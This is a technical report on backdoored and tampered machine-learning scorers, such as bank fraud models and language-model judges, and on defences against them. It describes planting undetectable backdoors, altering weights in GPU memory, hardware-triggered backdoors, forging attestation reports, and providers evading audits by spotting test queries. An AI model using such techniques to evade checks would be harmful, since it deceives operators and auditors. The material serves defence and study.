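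The white-box backdoors have drawbacks for the attacker. The change that activates them is the same for every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with its original can copy it. More fundamentally, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key to the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without it can efficiently find changes that work even better.

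Neither result shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor, and the white-box proofs don't cover large language models or fraud models built from decision trees. But the black-box proof covers any classifier with enough room in its input for a signature. A customer therefore can't rule out a backdoor in the most natural way, by sending many test cases to a supplier's model and checking that the answers look right.

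### White-box backdoors in practical networks

In 2022 the white-box proofs applied only to networks that few companies would deploy, and three papers from 2026 narrow that gap. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. On one standard image set, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors were right about 56% of the time on average (an advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer might notice the larger loss, but only with a clean copy for comparison.

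Choudhary and colleagues also prove that detection is infeasible if a known statistical problem, sparse PCA, is hard. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce such a noisy model, so an inspector could treat the noise itself as suspicious. Eggen and colleagues built a similar backdoor without the added noise. None of the five defences they tried removed it without making the model useless, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

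Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee, though for a narrower class of deep networks. These networks must take whole numbers as input and have a random first layer that training does not change, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For these networks, the honest and backdoored versions are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The key lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input with almost the same output. With a backdoored scorer, the owner could potentially find a fraudulent payment that scores like a harmless one.

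The argument against testing still assumes that the operator has to use the supplied model, can't check how the supplier made it, can judge it only by its answers, and can be safe only by finding any backdoor in it. Researchers have questioned each assumption.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender doesn't have to detect a backdoor before removing it. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to pick out suspicious returns, and the company that supplies the model secretly sells approval to tax evaders.

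The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute x + y by choosing a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it to add the two results. Each round takes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. The most common answer over many rounds is therefore almost certainly right, even if we don't know which inputs are faulty.

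A defender can sometimes estimate the score of a suspect case without asking the model to score that case. If the true score is close to a linear function of the facts, the defender picks two random cases that lie on a straight line with the suspect case, asks the model to score them, and extends the line to estimate the suspect's score. The defender repeats this with new random cases and takes the median of the estimates. This works because an attacker can choose the suspect case but not the random ones, and a model that passed its accuracy test must score most random cases correctly. The defender doesn't need to trust the model but does need to know that the true score is close to linear.

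That knowledge is a demanding requirement. The proofs cover true scores that are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain other simple functions, with cases spread evenly over a known region. Real payments are not spread evenly. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. To keep the final error within δ for a case with *n* facts, the supplied model must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most cases. With 100 facts and a tolerance of 0.05, the model's error must be within 0.000025. A bank that knew its problem was this simple could more easily train its own model.

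Cruder ways of removing a backdoor are not guaranteed to work. Further fine-tuning worked well in BadJudge, but Choudhary and colleagues found it unreliable against their backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can fail completely, because any neural network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it.

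Smoothing, which averages the scores of slightly altered copies of a case, has a similar weakness. It can work if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But Goldwasser and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that an attacker who controls the model can also corrupt the scores of all the nearby cases.

### Training the scorer again from trusted data

An operator can retrain the scorer instead of using the supplied model, which discards the old weights and any backdoor in them. Retraining a logistic regression takes little compute, and the bank's main task is to check the labels against its customers' original complaints. Many companies could also retrain a 7-billion-weight judge. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned each of theirs in about five hours on four graphics processors.

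But fine-tuning replaces only the last stage of training. Another developer trained the base model on text from the web, and Tong and colleagues expect planted text to enter at that stage. Retraining a large base model is too expensive for nearly everyone who uses one. The operator would also need a trustworthy source of random numbers, since the white-box attacks corrupt only that source.

### Looking inside the model

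Inspection requires access to the model's weights, not only its answers. It can detect the black-box construction because the signature check is in the weights, but the white-box proofs show that it can fail for some networks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) adds that the outcome depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

Kaneko's proof covers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such a backdoor to work, training has to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn was also too hard for the attacker to plant. The argument does not cover the cryptographic backdoors, because their makers write to the weights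 directly or tamper with the randomness of training.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. Kaneko first used a secret rule that depended on one number in a list of 16. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither side's models did better than guessing. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. On three published attacks, average accuracy was 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

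Defenders have difficulty getting enough examples. With 100 triggered examples of the simple rule, the defender's accuracy was only 51% to 59%, and a bank that has traced five stolen payments has far fewer. Software that works backwards from a model's weights to likely triggers can supply more examples. In Kaneko's tests, this worked for triggers that combined up to about eight pieces of text, but with ten it usually failed within the 10,000 examples allowed.

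Kaneko's result implies that a dishonest labelling worker's backdoor has no cryptographic protection if the bank can read the model's weights and collect enough examples. The result gives the bank no such assurance about a vendor, who can write anything into the weights.

### Controlling where the model comes from

The remaining reply is to reject the assumption that the operator can't check how the supplier made the model. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues discusses verified training, in which the supplier provides a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. An attacker could corrupt only the random numbers used in training, so the proof has to cover those too. The operator can supply them, the supplier can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

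Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It also suits only suppliers of computing power. A bank that hires a company for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against, because it is paying the company partly to design one. Provenance records and signed model files are easier to produce. A signature can show that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but a supplier can also sign a backdoored model.

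Customers of a hosted service have the fewest options. Without the vendor's cooperation, a bank that uses Jev can't read the model's weights, retrain it or verify its training, so the bank can only test it as a black box. The bank could still try a method that removes a backdoor without finding it, since this needs only the model's answers, but nobody has shown that the method works on this kind of model.

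## Tampering with a deployed scorer, and proof of which scorer ran

A bank that trains its own fraud model and checks every label can still act on false scores if someone alters the model, or a component around it, after approval.

### From stored weights to recorded decision

The payment with all three warning signs should score 0.95. The bank keeps the weights that produce this score in a file. When a server starts, software copies the weights into memory, and the processor uses that copy for every payment until the next restart. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The serving software passes each payment's facts to the model and returns the score. Firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine and runs its components, operates below the software.

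A bank that uses an outside model may send its requests through a gateway, a program that holds the bank's access keys and selects the provider and model for each request. If the model is a language-model judge, the bank's software also adds a rubric or prompt. The decision rule then applies the thresholds, and a database stores the result. Someone with the right access can interfere at any of these points.

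| Point | Example of an alteration | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The weight for a new payee changes from 3 to −3 | It scores 0.04, and the bank releases it |
| Memory or firmware | The same change, made only to the running copy | It scores 0.04, although the file is still correct |
| Serving software | The program returns an earlier payment's score | The rule acts on a score that belongs to another payment |
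| Gateway | Requests go to a different model | The score comes from a model the bank never approved |
| Rubric or prompt | A new sentence excuses unfamiliar devices | A sound model applies the wrong standard |
| Threshold | Both thresholds rise to 1.00 | It correctly scores 0.95, and the bank releases it |
| Stored result | Someone overwrites 0.95 with 0.05 | The bank releases it if the rule has not yet read the score |

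Some of the evidence that exposes a compromised scorer also exposes the threshold change, although that change is not compromise of the scorer as defined earlier. Overwriting a stored score after the decision moves no money, but it still does harm because the bank may later use the false record to investigate a fraud or check whether the model is working.

A change made only in memory disappears when the server restarts and loads the correct file. Restarting ends the attack but also destroys the best evidence of it, so a bank that suspects this kind of tampering should copy the memory before restarting anything.

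### Changing a model while it runs

In the usual number formats, one bit stores the sign, so flipping it turns a weight of 3 into −3. University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in GPU memory and reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, calls this a flaw that no software patch can fix. Error-correcting memory is a fairly simple remedy. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, recommends it for most of the affected models, and newer chips such as the H100 have it built in. The attack mainly concerns servers that several customers share. It is also poorly suited to stealing a payment, because a bank would probably notice within hours if its fraud model suddenly stopped working.

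The security company Eclypsium demonstrated subtler changes in October 2026, in work that its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as a partnership with NVIDIA. In one demonstration, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This demonstration is the most relevant here because a model that estimates a probability is a scorer. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home rather than seek care immediately. 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, adds that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

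The model is vulnerable between being checked and being used. Software may verify the file as it loads, but Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), warns that "a sufficiently privileged component can alter that state" afterwards. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) mentions firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices as such components, and identifies the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target.

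The condition "sufficiently privileged" matters because an attacker who already controls a bank's server has simpler options, such as making the serving software return a false score. Such an attacker would alter the weights in memory mainly because the model file and the code would both pass inspection afterwards. 何 gives no figure for how far the invasion probability rose and does not report whether the model's other answers changed, so the demonstrations leave open how precisely an attacker could target one group of payments.

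NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Those protections work only if the operator has switched them on and the attacker doesn't control the component that enforces them, so the reply is consistent with Eclypsium's finding. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the research. Eclypsium believes the same kind of attack would work on other makers' hardware.

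A laboratory test by another security company, Stealthium, suggests how a defender might catch such a change. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) had a malicious software module rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory, using a published technique that changes the model's answers on a chosen subject by making a small change to one layer. They explain that security tools focused on the main processor miss this kind of attack, whereas their own sensor traces each GPU operation to the code that issued it. That should help on a scoring server, which normally only reads its weights after loading them, so any code that then writes to them is suspicious. The company tested its own product against its own attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the sensor would perform in a busy data centre.

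### What attackers have done to AI gateways

The intrusions investigators have found in live AI systems had different aims. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three that Microsoft investigated. The actions in the last column below are inferred from the access the attackers gained, and Microsoft did not observe any of them.

| System | What the attackers did | What the same access might do to a score |
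|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | Stole keys and database records, prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency and secured a way back in | Send requests to a different model |
| RAGFlow, which finds documents for language models to use | Altered the application to copy newly entered access keys | Change the documents or the model's answers |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | Searched other programs' settings for secrets and mined cryptocurrency | Rewrite results as they pass between stages |

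Microsoft reports no altered scores or model answers in any of the three cases. The RAGFlow intrusion came closest to that kind of tampering. The attackers changed the application's start-up code to load their own code, which captured keys and the settings entered with them. They also suppressed errors so that the application would keep working if the theft failed. Someone who can do that can probably change an answer too, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers were mainly after credentials.

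This is only moderate evidence that nobody altered a score. Microsoft reconstructed the intrusions from records of programs, files and network connections. Such records are good for finding new code and unexpected connections, but might not show a change to one number in a database.

The attackers' motives are better evidence. Whatever the server was for, anyone can use a stolen key or a hijacked processor, but a false score is valuable only to someone with a case in that system. An intruder who wants to mine cryptocurrency has no reason to learn how a bank scores its payments, but a fraudster might buy access from that intruder.

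Access was sometimes very easy to get. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key. Wiz also ran decoy servers, where attackers stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency, ran commands and attempted prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

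In October 2026, an attacker distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM to its users. The company had accidentally published a file containing an internal key in May. It removed the file but did not revoke the key, which the attacker used to gain control of all the project's code repositories. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the malicious version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

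This attack was also aimed at credentials. But *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malicious version ran whenever Python started and could load further code from elsewhere. An attacker who can load new code can change aims later, so a bank that installed this version should check its scores as well as replace its credentials.

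Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as strictly as an organisation's most sensitive store of passwords. That includes keeping its management pages off the open internet and blocking outgoing connections except to approved services. The bank should also record every change to the gateway's routing, because a request sent to the wrong model can still return a plausible score.

### Which evidence exposes which change

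Security engineers have several ways to prove that a file, a program or a record is the right one. Each covers only part of the path from the weights to the decision.

| Evidence | Changes it exposes | What the operator has to trust | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Edits to a stored file | The place that holds the correct hash | Seconds of computing |
| Signature | Edits to a stored file, or a file from the wrong publisher | The publisher's control of its private key | Seconds of computing, plus managing the keys |
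| Tamper-evident log | Later changes to stored scores and decisions | An outsider who keeps copies of the log's summary | Little storage or computing |
| Attestation | The wrong model, rubric or software at start-up | The chip maker, its firmware and the list of approved versions | About 2% of speed at best |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A score that the declared model would not give | The mathematics and the proof software | Too much for routine use on large language models |

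### Hashes and signed files

Changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different hash, so a small edit is as easy to detect as a large one. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that changing a handful of neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model (TechRadar, *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*). If someone made such a change to a model file after approval, its hash would no longer match that of the approved file.

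The check is quick. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can hash the whole model in 28 seconds, and the bank has to do this only when the model loads.

A hash is useless if the attacker can also replace the stored value it is compared with. A digital signature reduces this risk because the publisher creates it from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NVIDIA, for example, signs models in its catalogue so that customers can confirm that they came from a trusted source and that nobody has altered them since. The bank can sign its own rubrics, prompts and thresholds in the same way, and even the smallest of these files merits a signature as much as a large model does.

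Signing makes the private key a target, and the LiteLLM incident shows how that might go wrong. The attacker controlled the project's official repositories, so a release process that signed every new version automatically would probably have signed the malicious one too. (Requiring two people to approve each release would make this harder.)

These checks also don't detect changes made after the file loads, which is the weakness Eclypsium exploited. The bank could partly address this by repeatedly hashing the weights in memory. But the hashing relies on the operating system to supply the real contents of memory, and an attacker who controls the operating system could supply a clean copy instead.

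### Logs that expose a changed record

A stored score needs different protection, because the bank creates a new one for every payment and can't publish an approved value in advance. Many tamper-evident logs use a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h = H(h_left ‖ h_right)

The symbol ‖ means placing one value after the other. The software repeats this step until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root.

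Suppose the bank sends the root to an outside auditor every night. If an employee later changes a stored score from 0.95 to 0.05, the recalculated root no longer matches the auditor's copy. The bank can also prove that a particular record was in the log without revealing the others. For a day with 100,000 payments, such a proof takes at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each, because 2¹⁷ is the smallest power of two above 100,000.

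The auditor's copy is essential because an employee who can rewrite the whole log can also calculate a new root for it. The log protects a record only once it has been entered, so if the serving software changes a score from 0.95 to 0.05 before writing the record, the log preserves the false score.

### Attestation

To know which software produced a score, the bank can run the scorer in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions. Attestation proves to a remote party what the environment contained when it started.

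The checker sends a new random number. The processor hashes the environment's initial code and settings to produce a measurement, then signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip maker has certified. The checker confirms that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches an approved version, and that the random number is the one they sent. The last check prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

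The measurement describes only the state at startup, so protection after that depends on the isolation. Isolation should block the easiest route in Eclypsium's report, because the host's operating system and drivers are outside the protected environment. It doesn't help if the attacker has corrupted the firmware that enforces it, or if the approved software contains a flaw that lets an attacker in. For a large model, the GPU must have similar protection, because attesting only the main processor would leave the weights in GPU memory exposed.

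NVIDIA reports that its GPUs run models at up to 98% of normal speed with this protection on. In that best case, a bank would need about 2% more machine time, but the figure comes from the company that sells the chips. Bicakci gives no figure and advises operators to measure the slowdown in their own systems, since it depends on factors such as the length of the input. Starting a fresh environment for every case would add further delay.

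Attestation is especially useful to customers of a hosted model, who can't hash the model file because they never receive it. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected environment and publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A bank using such a service could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the vendor had not silently replaced the model.

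### One signed record for each evaluation

Attestation shows which scorer was running but not which score it gave to which case. Bicakci's design for a grant agency connects these facts in what the paper calls an attested evaluation bundle. It works as follows:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs and publishes a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. This prevents the agency from quietly redefining the correct version later.
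2. When a proposal arrives, intake software cleans it as described earlier and records hashes of the original file and the cleaned text.
3. The protected environment starts, and the processor signs a measurement of the model, rubric, prompt and software. An independent verifier compares this with the manifest.
4. Inside the environment, software checks the cleaned text against the hash recorded at intake. It adds the prompt and rubric, hashes the complete input, runs the model and hashes the output.
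5. The software obtains a timestamp from an outside authority and signs everything together, using a key created inside the environment for that session.

In symbols, the evidence and the finished bundle are

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ‖ Sign(E)

H_orig is the hash of the original file, H_can of the cleaned text, H_I of the complete input and H_O of the output. M is the measurement, A is the processor's signed report, τ is the time and O is the output. The agency stores the bundle in a Merkle-tree log, and the human panel sees it next to the proposal.

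Suppose an applicant appeals and the auditor obtains the bundle. The auditor checks that the processor's signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the manifest, that the output and the original file match their hashes, and that the timestamp is from a trusted authority and predates the dispute. If an official raised the score from 6 to 9 after the evaluation, the signature would no longer be valid. If someone swapped the rubric, the measurement would not match. The original file's hash would also expose a stale answer like those in the DICE tests.

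An agency would need to fix the design's weaknesses before relying on it. The most serious is that the cleaning happens outside the protected environment. Altered cleaning software could drop a page from the proposal and record a hash of the shortened text. The text would match that hash inside the protected environment, and all five of the auditor's checks would pass. To catch this, the auditor has to clean the original file again with trusted software and compare the results. In the security analysis, Bicakci expects an auditor to verify the cleaning, but the list of checks omits this step.

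The bundle also doesn't show how many times the agency ran the model. Language models can give different scores to the same text, so a dishonest official could evaluate a friend's proposal ten times and keep the best result. Each of the ten bundles would be valid, and the official could discard the other nine before they reached the log. The agency could prevent this by having the auditor issue a single-use number for each proposal and requiring the bundle to include it.

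A smaller gap is that the formula for the processor's report omits the session key, although Bicakci writes that the report certifies it. The formula covers only the measurement, the random number and the time. The report must also cover the session key, or someone could attach a genuine report to a bundle signed with their own key.

If the agency kept the manifest, it would decide for itself which version counts as correct. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep it instead. The bundle leaves out the final decision, which the panel makes and records separately. That suits a grant agency, but a bank makes most decisions by a fixed rule. The bank would also need to run that rule inside the protected environment and include the thresholds and the action in the signed evidence. Otherwise, an insider could raise both thresholds to 1.00 without invalidating any signature.

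Bicakci presents the design without an implementation or measurements. The design is plausible because its parts are established technologies, but the paper doesn't show how quickly it would process several thousand proposals or how often a harmless software update would make a valid evaluation fail the checks.

### Attacks with physical access

All of this depends on the secrecy of the keys inside the processor, and researchers have extracted such keys from real machines. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD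 systems. With Intel attestation keys, they could forge reports that software was running in a protected environment when it was not. They also used the forgery to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs. A few weeks earlier, a team led by KU Leuven had attacked Intel and AMD machines with older memory, using a device that cost about $50.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is accurate, but it leaves a problem for customers who use attestation because they don't want to trust whoever houses the server. An employee of the hosting company might be able to open the bank's servers, which a thief who sends payments through the bank can't do.

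An attacker may not need to reach the bank's own server. They could buy a similar machine, extract its attestation key and use it to sign false reports. Whoever checks a report should therefore confirm that it comes from a genuine chip and from a machine known to be in the right data centre. Bicakci suggests using hardware from more than one maker for important decisions. If two such environments have to produce matching evidence, an attacker has to break both kinds of hardware.

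### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For a scorer, the operator first publishes a commitment C, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each case x with score u, the operator then proves this statement:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and f_W(x) = u.

Here f_W(x) is the score that a model with weights W gives to case x. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. The operator can't feasibly produce a valid proof for a score the committed model would not give.

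This proof covers changes that the other methods miss. If someone changes the score by flipping a bit in memory or altering the serving software, or if a gateway sends the case to another model, no valid proof exists for the resulting score. The person checking doesn't have to trust the processor, its maker or the hosting company, but still needs to know that x contains the right facts. The proof also has to cover the rubric, if there is one, and it doesn't cover the thresholds unless the operator adds the decision rule to the statement being proved.

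The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Bicakci notes that researchers have produced them for selected neural networks, but considers the computation prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights. The time and memory required depend on the model's design, the length of the text and how the proof system represents numbers. A model like the bank's original one, with three weights and a starting value, involves so little arithmetic that a proof should be practical. The bank might therefore be able to prove the scores of a simple fraud model years before a grant agency could do so for its language-model judge.

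### An approved backdoor passes every check

Each of these methods compares the scorer with a version that somebody approved. If the approved version already contains a backdoor, the comparison succeeds.

A talk at OWASP's 2026 application-security conference in the United States described an example of this. Researchers had made a backdoored adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a larger model, for a security model that Cisco uses in its products. The adapter passed a byte-for-byte hash comparison and reacted only to a hidden phrase. According to the talk's abstract, none of the provenance checks in current use could detect it. The speakers recommended signing an inventory of the model's contents, scanning the weights before release and monitoring each time a live system loads a model. Only the scan looks for a backdoor in a file that is otherwise in order. The abstract reports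 that the scanner found the altered layers without error, but mentions testing it only against the attack the speakers had disclosed. The scanner might miss other backdoors, and the white-box proofs discussed earlier show that no efficient scanner can find the backdoors in some networks.

Approval tests can also miss a backdoor that activates only on particular hardware. The security company CertiK demonstrated one in November 2026, as reported in The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). It uses small differences in how processors round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that carry out the same calculation in a different order can therefore get different results from identical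 weights. CertiK's demonstration made an AI agent use its tools in ways that depended on the hardware, and did not involve a scorer. But a bank that tested a model on one kind of chip and deployed it on another could approve a file whose hidden behaviour never appeared in testing. Testing on the same hardware as the live system would remove this gap.

Suppose the bank approves the backdoored fraud model from the earlier example. The file's hash is correct, the vendor's signature is valid, and attestation confirms that the approved model is running. When a thief sends a fraudulent payment with the trigger, the model scores it at 0.04. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the approved model produced this score, and the log would preserve it unchanged.

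## Detecting compromise from scores and outcomes

The bank in that example can discover the theft only by observing the live scorer. It can track the distribution of scores, send in test payments whose correct scores it knows, rescore some payments with another scorer, and count the frauds that customers report later. How well each method works depends mainly on whether the attacker changed many scores or a few.

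### Tracking the distribution of scores

Banks commonly monitor a model with the population stability index, which compares the current distribution of scores with an earlier one. The bank divides the scores into bands. If e is the expected share of cases in a band and a is the actual share, the index is the sum over all the bands of

(a − e) ln(a / e)

It is 0 when the shares match and grows as they diverge. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a significant change.

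Suppose an attacker makes the scorer release 20 of the 100 payments it would normally block each day. If the bands are the bank's three actions, the blocked share falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, and the released share rises from 99% to 99.02%. The index is

(0.0008 − 0.001) ln(0.0008 / 0.001) + (0.9902 − 0.99) ln(0.9902 / 0.99) ≈ 0.00004

The usual alarm level is more than 2,000 times higher. Even if the attacker released 99 of the 100 payments, the index would reach only 0.005, because the bank blocks so few payments. Shuffling every score at random, as in the earlier sabotage example, would leave the index at exactly 0.

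A fixed alarm level also does not adjust for the number of cases. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, criticise fixed levels for raising too many alarms in small samples and too few in large ones. When nothing has changed, chance produces an index of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n the number of cases. For a lender with 100 applications a month and ten equal bands, that is 0.09, so the index would pass 0.1 in about a third of months even if nothing had changed. For the bank, it is 0.00002. The bank could lower its alarm level to 0.00006, which the index would exceed by chance on about one day in twenty, but the attack would still not raise the index that far.

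The number of blocked payments is a better signal because the other 99,900 payments don't dilute it. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate, its standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. A fall to 80 is two standard deviations, and chance would produce a fall that large on about eight days a year, so one such day is weak evidence of compromise.

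The cumulative sum test adds up these shortfalls from day to day. If xₜ is the number of blocks on day t, the bank calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 100 − xₜ − 5)

and raises an alarm when S passes 50. Subtracting 5 each day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the floor of zero keeps a run of busy days from hiding a later shortfall. With 80 blocks a day, S rises by 15 a day and passes 50 on the fourth. False alarms would occur about once in two and a half years. An attacker who released only five frauds a day would last five or six weeks on average.

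These figures assume a steady rate of fraud. Real fraud comes in waves, which makes the daily number vary more and the test less sensitive. An attacker could also restore the total by raising the scores of 20 harmless payments, although those customers might then complain that the bank had blocked their payments.

If the thief's 20 payments are additional frauds that nobody would otherwise have attempted, the bank still blocks 100 payments and reviews 900. It releases 99,020 instead of 99,000, but that total normally varies by about 300 from day to day.

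### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the operator sends a case with an established correct score through the live system. The bank might send a payment with all three warning signs, which should score 0.95. A score of 0.05 would be strong evidence that something between intake and the decision rule had changed. The test also covers the extraction and interpreting components, which a check of the model file does not.

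Whether the tests work depends on which cases the attacker has chosen to release. If the altered scorer releases one in five serious frauds at random, ten test frauds have an 89% chance of exposing it. If it releases only payments to an accomplice's account, ordinary test frauds won't expose it, just as random tests miss a rare trigger.

The tests also fail if the attacker can recognise them. Someone who controls the serving software can return the correct score for every test and false scores for chosen payments. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that sell access to language models, describes how a dishonest provider could cheat an audit by detecting and evading benchmark questions, or by randomly mixing answers from the genuine model and a substitute.

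A bank's test payments would be easy to spot if they came from a dedicated account or repeated the same case every night. Better tests are real past payments with some details changed, entered at intake like any other payment and at irregular times. Only people who can't change the scorer should have access to the list of tests. The bank must also cancel each test payment after the decision rule has acted, and keep it out of the training data, without marking it in any field that reaches the scorer.

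### Re-scoring a sample

Re-scoring needs no disguise because the bank chooses the cases afterwards. It draws a random sample of past payments and scores them again with a separate, trusted scorer. Suppose it samples a share r of payments, the attacker has altered the scores of m payments, and the trusted scorer recognises each of these with probability s. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − rs)ᵐ

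With 20 altered scores a day, m is 140 after a week. If the bank re-scores 1% of payments and the trusted scorer detects every altered score it checks, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76%. This rises to 95% after 15 days. If the trusted scorer detects only half of the altered scores it checks, the chance after a week is about 50%. Unlike counting blocks, re-scoring works equally well whether the attacker diverted existing frauds or added new ones.

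The trusted scorer can be a clean copy of the approved model or a different model. A copy of a simple fraud model should return exactly the same score, so any difference is a warning sign, and the copy needs little enough compute that the bank could run it on every payment. But if the approved model has a backdoor, the copy has it too and would return the same score of 0.04. A different model might give that payment 0.95, but its scores would also differ on many legitimate payments.

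Those disagreements limit re-scoring more than the cost of computing does. At Jev's price, the bank could re-score all 99,000 released payments for less than $3 a day. But if the second model wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 990 false alarms a day, more than the 900 cases the reviewers can handle. Re-scoring only 1% of the payments would produce about ten false alarms a day at the same error rate.

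That sample would contain an altered payment about once in five days, but an ordinary missed fraud about once a day. A confirmed fraud in the sample would therefore usually be an honest mistake by the scorer. (Different models also tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers s.)

Sending randomly chosen releases straight to human reviewers is a weaker check. If the reviewers used 45 of their 900 daily review slots for this, they would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the 140 payments in a week.

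### Comparing the scores with later fraud

An attacker who lowers a score can get a fraudulent payment released, but can't stop the victim from complaining. If the scorer is calibrated, the scores of the released payments predict about 99 frauds a day, as calculated earlier. The attack adds 20 frauds a day with low scores, so the prediction barely changes while the true number rises to 119. Over a week, the bank would expect 693 frauds and find 833 if every victim complained. That gap is more than five standard deviations, and it is the same for diverted and additional payments.

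The complaints arrive late, and lenders have to wait much longer for their outcomes. The gap may also have a cause other than an attack. An uncompromised scorer that estimates the fraud rate among released payments at 0.10% when it is actually 0.12% would produce the same gap. The bank should therefore compare the gap with the gaps from earlier months.

### Equifax's scoring error in 2022

The Equifax error mentioned earlier shows how long a widespread fault can last even when nobody is trying to hide it. The main official account, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2025), traces the error to a code change on 17 March 2022 in the server that ran some of Equifax's scoring models. The server began calculating facts that depend on dates, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The models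 scored people on false information, so a check of the model files would have found nothing wrong.

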